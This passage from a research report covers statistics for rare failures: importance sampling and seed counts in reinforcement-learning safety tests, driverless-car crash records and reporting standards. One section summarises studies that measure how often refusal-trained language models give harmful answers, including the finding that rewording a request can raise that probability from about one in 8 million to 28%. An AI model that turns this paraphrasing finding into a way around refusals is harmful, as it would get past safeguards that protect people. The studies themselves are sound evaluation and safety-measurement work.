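The test used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Some failures lay outside the learned set. With a million episodes and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound from ordinary testing was 1.43%. The true failure rate was about 1.37%.

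The bound is much less useful for a short test. At 95% confidence, 1,000 episodes of the original two-region example give an upper bound of 1.8%, although the estimate is 0.05%. An ordinary test of the same length gives an upper bound of 0.3% if it finds no violations. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the weighted test needs about 37,500 episodes and the ordinary test about 12,000. The weighted bound is better only when the team wants a bound within about 15% of the true rate.

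Nearly all of the 1.8% comes from the last term, which allows for violations that the test missed. A tighter formula could lower the figure only so far, because about 500 of the 1,000 episodes started on open floor, and 500 clean episodes can't rule out a violation rate of 0.6% there. To claim a lower rate, the team has to assume something about the open floor or test it more. Importance sampling can measure known dangers in relatively few episodes, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to show that there are no others.

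### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can produce a rare output because it receives an unusual prompt, or because it picks its words at random and occasionally gives an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed eight kinds of random text to three small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular word fragment would be the model's top choice for what comes next. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

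"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared four methods, each with a budget of about 65,000 runs of the model. Two used importance sampling, looking for inputs that make the target output more likely. The other two measured the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare output. Both importance-sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods, although the ranking varied with the kind of text. The simplest extrapolation, which assumed a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

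Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. Those probabilities wouldn't be available in real use, so the unadjusted methods may do worse than the comparison suggests. Each target was also just one word fragment, and the fragments in the random text were chosen independently of each other.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would fail. But it's easy to calculate how often each code should appear if the codes behave like random numbers.

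*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied unusual answers to a fixed prompt. The team gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

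Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. The team instead sampled from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, this could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

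The evidence is weakest for the rarest harmful answers. At a probability of one in 10,000, the reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. The team excluded requests whose samples had no harmful answers, so if many requests had this probability, the remaining reference estimates would be about 58% too high on average. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model, which sometimes misjudges, to identify harmful answers.

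A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Taking more samples from one prompt doesn't measure this variation, just as running more episodes with one seed doesn't measure variation between seeds.

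Yang and colleagues tested rarer outputs, down to one in a billion, and chose events whose true probabilities they could estimate reliably. In most cases, the event was that a certain word fragment appeared. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that kept it close to the original. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples of the smaller of their two models were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeated tests.

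Training the copy takes a lot of compute, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how rare the event is. The table shows the compute needed to estimate an event's probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, for events in which three given words appear in order.

| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples | Weighted samples | Total compute, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more than ordinary sampling |
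| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times more |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times less |

The savings were smaller when the words could appear in any order, because the copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

Splitting is harder to use with text because there is no obvious measure of how close a half-written answer is to a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by applying splitting to the model's internal activity. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) devotes more of its sampling to promising openings. It samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require training a copy, but its formula for the required sample size is an approximation that holds for large samples.

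### Forecasting from small samples

Even with an efficient estimator, developers can't test every prompt that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful output. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme value theory predicts a straight line, then extended the line to larger numbers of prompts.

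The forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 prompts and covered up to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Overall, they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would still be serious for a developer who wants to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a thousand.

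Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways to give the same information. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

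*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) combines extrapolation with importance sampling. The method strengthens the effect of fine-tuning until failures are common, then extrapolates along a straight line back to the original model's failure rate. In one example, 1,024 responses from the strengthened model included 124 failures. Reweighting those failures gives a second estimate. The two estimates are useful checks on each other, because the second doesn't depend on the straight line but can miss failures that the strengthened model rarely produces.

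### What it would cost to test every seed

All of these methods reduce the number of episodes needed, but not the number of seeds. Each estimate applies to one policy or model, so a team making a claim about a training method has to repeat the whole procedure for every seed.

In the humanoid experiment, training took about 275,000 episodes per policy. Based on that experiment, the table gives a rough count of the episodes needed to train a given number of seeds and estimate each policy's failure rate to within a factor of three. It assumes that every policy is as hard to test as the one in the experiment.

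| Seeds | Training | Ordinary tests | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 million | 2.6 million | 75,000 |
| 29 | 8.0 million | 14.8 million | 435,000 |
| 59 | 16.2 million | 30.1 million | 885,000 |

Ordinary testing takes nearly twice as many episodes as training, while testing with importance sampling takes only about 5% as many as training. Importance sampling therefore reduces test episodes by a factor of 34, but reduces the total, including training, by a factor of 2.7. It also needs a separate predictor for each policy, which takes 70 minutes per policy, or 69 hours for 59 seeds.

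Importance sampling would let a team train and test 13 seeds with the episodes needed to train five and test them in the ordinary way. If all 13 were safe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe seeds would be 21%, compared with 45% for five safe seeds.

Training one predictor on the records of a few seeds and using it for all the others would save time, but the shared predictor would be most likely to miss a seed that fails in a new way, which is the kind the team is looking for.

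## What driving records show about rare harm

A company that runs driverless cars on public roads can count crashes directly, with miles taking the place of episodes, so it doesn't have to assume that a simulator matches the world. But fatal crashes are so rare that even a company with a large fleet needs years to learn much about them.

### How many miles it takes

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. By the earlier formula for a test with no failures, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

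Showing an improvement takes much longer. If human drivers have a death rate of λ_H and the cars have a lower rate λ, the distance is

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\lambda_H-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

If the cars' death rate is 20% lower, they need 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. We would expect about 99 deaths over those 11 billion miles. If the rate is only 5% lower, the cars need 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing an improvement in their rates takes far fewer miles.

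| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because the calculation assumes that the human rate is known and constant. The rate is an estimate, and it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

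A large improvement is easier to show. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths, we calculate that about 580 million miles would show this with the same confidence and power. We used exact Poisson probabilities here because the formula above relies on a bell curve, which fails when we expect only one or two deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said in 2026 that its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 580 million miles would take less than three years, while 11 billion miles would take 54 years.

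### Adding a prior belief

The RAND calculation ignores anything the developer knew before the cars went on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that this could include simulation results, or checks on a simple backup system that stops the car safely without machine learning. Bayesian inference can use such evidence, but when there are few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the full prior, which is hard to justify.

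Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states a target death rate ε, the probability θ that the cars already meet it, and the lowest rate that is physically achievable. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Suppose the claim is that the death rate is at most p, and the cars have driven n miles without a death. The most pessimistic prior then puts probability θ on the target itself and the rest just above p, because among cars that are too dangerous, those just above the limit are the most likely to produce a clean record. The resulting confidence c is given, to a close approximation, by

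$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate and ε at one hundredth of it. They found that an assessor who starts out 90% sure the cars meet the target needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. The table adds two other priors and shows how confident each assessor would be after 69 million clean miles.

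| Prior probability that the cars meet the target | Clean miles for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 95% | None | 98% |

Most of the saving in miles comes from the prior. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so a clean record over that distance only doubles the odds that the cars are safe. An assessor who claims to be 90% sure beforehand, but has evidence for only 50%, will report 95% confidence when 68% is justified. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no driving evidence to report that confidence. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying a strong enough prior remains an unsolved problem. They also show that no amount of driving can support a claim of a death rate below the target, because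 the prior contains no information about such rates.

With the 90% prior, we calculate that a single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Without a prior, the exact method needs 435 million after one death. The difference comes from the lowest achievable rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the most pessimistic prior assumes that cars meeting the target have this almost perfect rate, so the death counts heavily against the claim that these cars meet the target. The choice of lowest rate hardly matters for a clean record, but after one death, raising it to one per 10¹² miles would reduce the distance to about 900 million.

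### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. The company writes the analysis itself but uses crash reports that US regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The update it announced in September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo's human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. This matters because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver usually involves only one from Waymo's. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles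 per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look worse than they are.

The counts of Waymo crashes below follow from its published percentages. We calculated the intervals from exact Poisson limits, treating the benchmark as known.

| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
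| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

These data are more than enough to measure the reduction in injury and airbag crashes. They also show that serious crashes are much rarer than with human drivers, but because there were only three serious crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate.

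Driving records can't yet show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. As a rough guide, the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used implies about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of that length with no deaths would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cars do better than the national rate.

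A city record with no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety if human drivers would have had only a few. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 10 in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. With no crashes observed, the 95% upper bounds on Waymo's rate are about 30%, 84% and 158% of the human rate. The Atlanta result is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars having a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

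Waymo's methods come from its peer-reviewed research, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. An earlier study covered 7.1 million miles but still found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, so the study provided very little evidence about serious crashes.

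More miles reduce random error but don't correct errors in the human benchmark. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. We calculate that without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and older cars, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes, and that seems very unlikely.

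### When the software changes

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group. The published rates are therefore averages over many releases, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown, and they may not match the crash rate of the release on the road today.

If an update doubled the rate of every kind of crash, Waymo, at 4 million miles a week, would expect about 22 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 11. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that change 87% of the time. The expected number of serious crashes would rise only from 0.18 to 0.35, so the company would probably see none either way. Detecting the change from serious crashes alone, with 80% power, would take around 800 million miles, or nearly four years.

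The calculations by Kalra and Paddock and by Zhao and colleagues also assume a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest this could be a reasonable approximation if a separate backup system provides most of the safety and stays the same, but they note that updating the main software changes which failures the backup has to handle.

### Minor events as a substitute for severe ones

The update example shows why developers want to use common events to monitor rare ones. This method works in the example only because we assumed that all crash rates double together.

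Waymo's own record gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its human benchmark has about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applying this ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. If the ratio held for Waymo, chance would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from reporting, since Waymo has to include any alleged injury, however minor. The ratio predicted too many serious crashes here, but it could predict too few for a fleet with few minor crashes and an unusually high share of deadly ones.

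Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares human drivers' mix of crashes with that of automated driving systems (ADS) from all the companies that report to US regulators, and finds the same pattern of relatively few intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether any type of crash has become rarer per mile.

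The most minor events are probably the least useful as evidence about rare harm. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported between vehicles or with fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A change in the total number of collisions could easily come from bumps like these.

Another common measure is the disengagement, when control of a test vehicle switches from the software to the safety driver. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing. Their best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but they warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. Doing so gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger, and as the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention. The models also extrapolate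 from earlier versions of the software, so they can't detect that the latest update has made it worse until failures occur.

Some severe crashes have little connection with routine ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes a crash in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person. Counting low-speed bumps does not reveal how a car will behave with someone trapped underneath it, so finding that kind of failure in advance takes a test designed for it.

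### One fleet is not a sample of training runs

A thousand cars running the same software are more like extra episodes of one policy than like a thousand seeds, because they all share any flaw left by training. But the fleet's record may support a broader claim about how Waymo develops its software. Waymo evaluates each release before deployment, and it argues that good results on the road build confidence in that process. This seems reasonable, but the number of releases matters as well as the number of miles. Releases that build on earlier ones are not independent, and without separate crash rates for each release, we can't tell how much safety varies between them.

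Waymo's record is also subject to survivorship bias. According to IIHS, the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down driverless programmes. A fleet that has a severe crash early on may never reach 271 million miles, so the longest records will tend to come from developers whose cars did well.

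## What a study should plan and report

Doctors and manufacturers have rules for reporting a test in which nothing went wrong, and reinforcement-learning researchers have written advice on repeated training runs. A study of rare violations needs both, because its claim may depend on the number of seeds as well as episodes.

### Guidance on tests with no failures

Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to apply the rule of three to complications they had not yet seen. Drug regulators now require something similar. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a drug trial finds no case of a suspected side effect, researchers give 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. They can also calculate this limit separately for each age group or sex.

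Some medical teams work out this limit before they start. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that could enrol about 1,250 patients in two years. If none of them had a liver problem, the team could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The team expected about 16 liver problems, however, so it also included a comparison group. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, recommends that researchers always explain how they chose their sample size.

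Manufacturers have a formal standard for samples with no defects, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009). It uses the formula for a clean test, but adds a correction for defects that the inspector misses. If the inspector misses a share θ of them, the upper bound at confidence C after n clean items is

$$p_u=\frac{1-(1-C)^{1/n}}{1-\theta}.$$

If inspectors miss 10% of defects, 400 clean items provide only about as much evidence as 360 inspected without misses. ASTM recommends hiding genuine defects among the items to check that inspectors record them. It also recommends checking every recorded defect, because a single false alarm means the test no longer counts as clean. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and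 for how long.

Kaur's template applies these ideas to language models. It calls for the exact numbers of harmful outputs and independent trials, counted in the same unit. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. The template also calls for the smallest difference the test could detect, chosen in advance, and the test's success rate against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that included both counts for a harm rate. None of the nine gave enough information to tell how strongly the trials depended on one another.

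### Guidance on training runs and test conditions

Patterson and colleagues consider it risky to average over three or five runs, except in special cases such as a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. They tell researchers to state a hypothesis before the experiment and not to drop a run that went wrong or replace it with a new seed.

They also tried to reproduce published results for SAC on HalfCheetah. The original paper used five runs. Using 30 runs and an exploration phase that the paper had not mentioned, they matched its average but got a wider range of results. The match was closest when they kept only the best five of their 30 runs. This doesn't show that the original team selected its seeds, since five runs usually cover a narrower range than 30 anyway. But selecting seeds this way would invalidate a safety study. If 20% of a method's seeds are unsafe, five random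 seeds are all safe 33% of the time, while the best five of 30 are practically always safe.

Conference checklists require less. The checklist in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a question about whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. A team could answer yes without reporting any violation counts. The researchers answered yes, citing ten seeds and 99% intervals that use a normal approximation. We calculate that, with ten seeds, such an interval contains the true average only about 97% of the time, even if scores are normally distributed.

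A chapter in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that studies of safety-critical tasks report the worst case and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) as well as the uncertainty. However, its sample code uses the normal-approximation interval for violations, with a multiplier of 1.96, and that interval has zero width when a test finds no violations.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend writing a detailed definition of success before testing. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. The paper also recommends that studies report the number of runs as well as the success rate, describe the failures, and explain how the starting conditions relate to those in training.

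One of their examples shows why the starting conditions are not enough. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions, but after the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. No confidence bound from the first 20 runs would have allowed for that change.

Recent government guidance mostly concerns language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers mixed models, which can separate variation between groups from variation within them. Five seeds with a handful of violations are sparse data. For sparse data, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods, because a single best estimate from a mixed model does not show how uncertain that separation is.

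*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of uncertainty but requires the number of runs only for full credit. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results.

### A combined standard

We propose the following standard, which combines this guidance with the calculations in earlier sections. The last column shows how the team in the running example might complete it. Some of the details in that column are invented.

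| Item | What to report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim in numbers, and whether it covers one policy or the method | Each of these five policies touches an obstacle in under 3% of episodes |
| Violation | A definition written before testing, and how many staged violations the detector caught | Any contact with an obstacle; caught 50 of 50 |
| Seeds | Number started, failed and excluded, with reasons | 5 started, none failed or excluded |
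| Results | Episodes and violations for every seed | 0 of 100 for each seed |
| Bounds | Separate bounds for each policy and for the method | 3% for each policy; up to 71% of seeds could have rates above 1% |
| Smallest detectable problem | The violation rate and share of unsafe seeds that the study had a 95% chance of detecting | A 3% rate in one policy; a 45% share of seeds, if their policies violate often |
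| Checkpoint | The rule for choosing it | Always the last one |
| Stopping | The rule for ending the test | Fixed at 100 episodes in advance |
| Test distribution | How the test situations arise, and how they differ from training and intended use | New random layouts from the training generator; no sensor noise |
| Worst cases | The worst seed and the worst episode | All seeds equal; closest pass 2 cm |

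The count for every seed is the most useful of these items, because readers can calculate the bounds from it. If a paper gives intervals, it should also label them clearly. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) is a good example, since it lists its eight seeds and states that its intervals are "over episodes and not over seeds".

A study should decide in advance how to count seeds whose training fails. We would count them as unsafe unless the cause clearly had nothing to do with the method, such as a power cut. Suppose a team starts 31 seeds, drops two because training diverged, and finds that the other 29 are safe. The upper bound on the share of unsafe seeds is 10% if the team ignores the two failures and 19% if it counts them as unsafe.

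Yun and colleagues provide a good example of how to handle checkpoints. They used ten episodes at a time to choose one checkpoint per seed, then ran 1,000 episodes on the chosen one. They also include an appendix that lists the lowest safety rate of any seed.

Staged violations matter in simulation too, because a programming error can stop the counter from working. The simplest check is to run the whole test on a policy known to be bad. If the detector catches 50 of 50 staged contacts, it could still miss up to 6% of contacts, so the team should raise its bounds slightly.

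### From a claim to a budget

Suppose a researcher wants to say, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of a method's training runs produce a policy with a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. The simplest plan is to train one policy on each of S seeds, test each policy on m episodes, and make the claim only if no violations occur in any test.

The researcher could make this claim wrongly if the study includes no unsafe seeds, or if it includes some but their policies all pass by luck. If 10% of seeds are unsafe, the probability that a study of S seeds includes no unsafe ones is 0.9^S, which is 5.2% for 28 seeds and 4.7% for 29. The study therefore needs at least 29 seeds to keep the total probability of error within 5%. With 29, the probability that it includes unsafe seeds whose policies all pass can be no more than 0.3%.

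To find m, consider the hardest case to detect, in which 10% of policies violate exactly once in 1,000 episodes on average and the rest never do. A randomly chosen seed then has a clean test with probability 1 − 0.1(1 − 0.999^m), so the plan must satisfy

$$\big[\,1-0.1\,(1-0.999^{m})\,\big]^{S}\le 0.05 .$$

For 29 seeds, m is 3,986. More seeds leave more of the 5% for errors in testing, so each test can be shorter.

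| Seeds | Chance of no unsafe seeds | Chance that all unsafe seeds pass | Episodes per seed | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 3,986 | 115,594 |
| 35 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1,716 | 60,060 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1,278 | 51,120 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 668 | 40,080 |

Splitting the error evenly has no special merit. If training takes a lot of compute and testing takes little, the 29-seed plan is best.

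However, all of these plans reject too many good methods. If every policy violated only once in 100,000 episodes, a hundredth of the 1-in-1,000 limit, the 29-seed plan would still produce at least one violation 69% of the time. A better plan is to test each of the 29 policies on 12,150 episodes and allow each up to five violations. A policy at the limit passes this test only 1.9% of the time, so the total error stays below 5%. A method whose policies all violate once in 10,000 episodes passes the whole study about 95% of the time.

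This plan still requires all 29 policies to pass. If 2% of a method's seeds are unsafe, the method easily meets the 90% target, but there is only a 56% chance that all 29 seeds are safe. Allowing one policy to fail raises the chance of success to 77%, but requires 46 seeds and 13,200 episodes per seed. The researcher has to choose between these plans before seeing any results.

Computing time depends mostly on the simulator. In CRAX, 29 training runs take 14.5 billion steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing each policy for 12,150 episodes adds 352 million steps, or 2.4%. At the 13 minutes per run mentioned earlier, training would take a little over six hours on one graphics processor. Testing would take 6 to 17 minutes at CRAX's peak speeds. Tomilin and colleagues measured the older Safety-Gymnasium too, and it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second depending on the task. At those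 speeds, simulating the same training would take between eight days and eight weeks.

On a physical robot, at one minute per episode, 29 tests of 12,150 episodes would take eight months of non-stop running. The 60-seed plan would take 28 days. The time saved may justify the extra training if the policies are trained in a simulator, but under this plan the method fails after a single violation. Both plans take longer if the detector misses some violations. If it misses 10%, each test of 12,150 episodes has to grow to 13,500.

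### If only five seeds are affordable

Five safe seeds support the 90% claim with only 41% confidence, however long the tests are.

ASTM suggests reporting a clean result at several confidence levels, so that the reader can see the trade-off between confidence and the size of the bound. For five safe seeds, these are:

| Confidence | Upper bound on the share of unsafe seeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
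| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 60% |

The researcher can make a much stronger claim about the five policies themselves. After 10,000 clean episodes for each, an honest summary would be:

> We trained the method with five seeds, excluded none, and tested each final policy on 10,000 new episodes. We saw no violations. With 95% confidence, all five policies have violation rates below 1 in 2,000 under our test conditions. Five seeds are too few to show that the method is reliable, because at the same confidence level, up to 45% of training runs could still give a policy with a rate above 1 in 1,000.

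Other limited results need different wording.

| Result | Wording |
|---|---|
| One policy, 3,000 clean episodes | "This policy's violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 under our test conditions (95% confidence). We did not test other seeds." |
| Five seeds, one clearly unsafe | "One of five policies was unsafe. Up to 66% of training runs could give an unsafe policy (95% confidence)." |
| No violations in 500 episodes, against two for a rival | "We saw too few violations to tell which method is safer." |

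A researcher who needs the 90% claim but can't run 29 seeds could also switch to a task that takes less compute. Patterson and colleagues recommend this over running an incomplete experiment. In their comparison with rats, they argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research. The claim would then apply only to the smaller task, but the experiment would support it.

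### Objections

Few developers could afford to train a large model 29 times to measure how often training goes wrong. But a developer that makes a claim only about the model it will release doesn't need to. It should test that model thoroughly, avoid wording that suggests the training method is safe, and repeat the tests on any replacement.

Developers often have the resources to repeat the last stage of training, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did when they fine-tuned one model with three seeds. This measures how much results vary between runs of the last stage, but not how they would differ with a newly trained base model. Training a small model repeatedly can also help. Unsafe runs would be a reason to check the large model for the same problem, but finding none wouldn't show that the large model is free of it.

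Strict bounds could also discourage useful work, because an upper bound of 45% looks alarming and may make a small study seem worse than one that reports only an average. Medicine has a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can make a side effect that no trial participant had look more common than it is. This happens when readers mistake an upper limit for an estimate, so papers should always print the observed count next to the bound.

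Reviewers also have to accept wide bounds, or researchers will have a reason to hide them. Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible. A new method that works on three seeds can be a valuable demonstration. It can still be published under the standard above, which limits only what the paper can claim about safety.

The calculation sometimes supports a stronger claim than developers make. Kaur points out that 520 clean prompts support a stronger conclusion about a 1% harm rate than any claim in current system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

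A method with a valid proof doesn't need 29 seeds to support the property it proves, but someone still has to check the proof's assumptions and the software, as Yun and colleagues did with their large test. If every seed uses the same safety layer and no part of that layer is trained, it makes sense to concentrate on difficult episodes rather than extra seeds. If part of the layer is trained, as in Yun and colleagues' method, that part needs several seeds of its own.

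Runtime safeguards that have not been proven to work, such as a monitor that stops the robot before a collision, need more testing. Suppose a policy steers the robot toward a collision in 1% of episodes, and the team wants to show that the monitor misses at most 1% of these, for an overall collision rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The monitor has to stop 299 of them without a miss, and collecting that many takes about 29,900 ordinary episodes. Testing the complete system directly takes about the same number, 29,956. Staging the 299 dangerous moments takes far fewer episodes, but it is a valid substitute only if real ones are no harder for the monitor to catch than staged ones.
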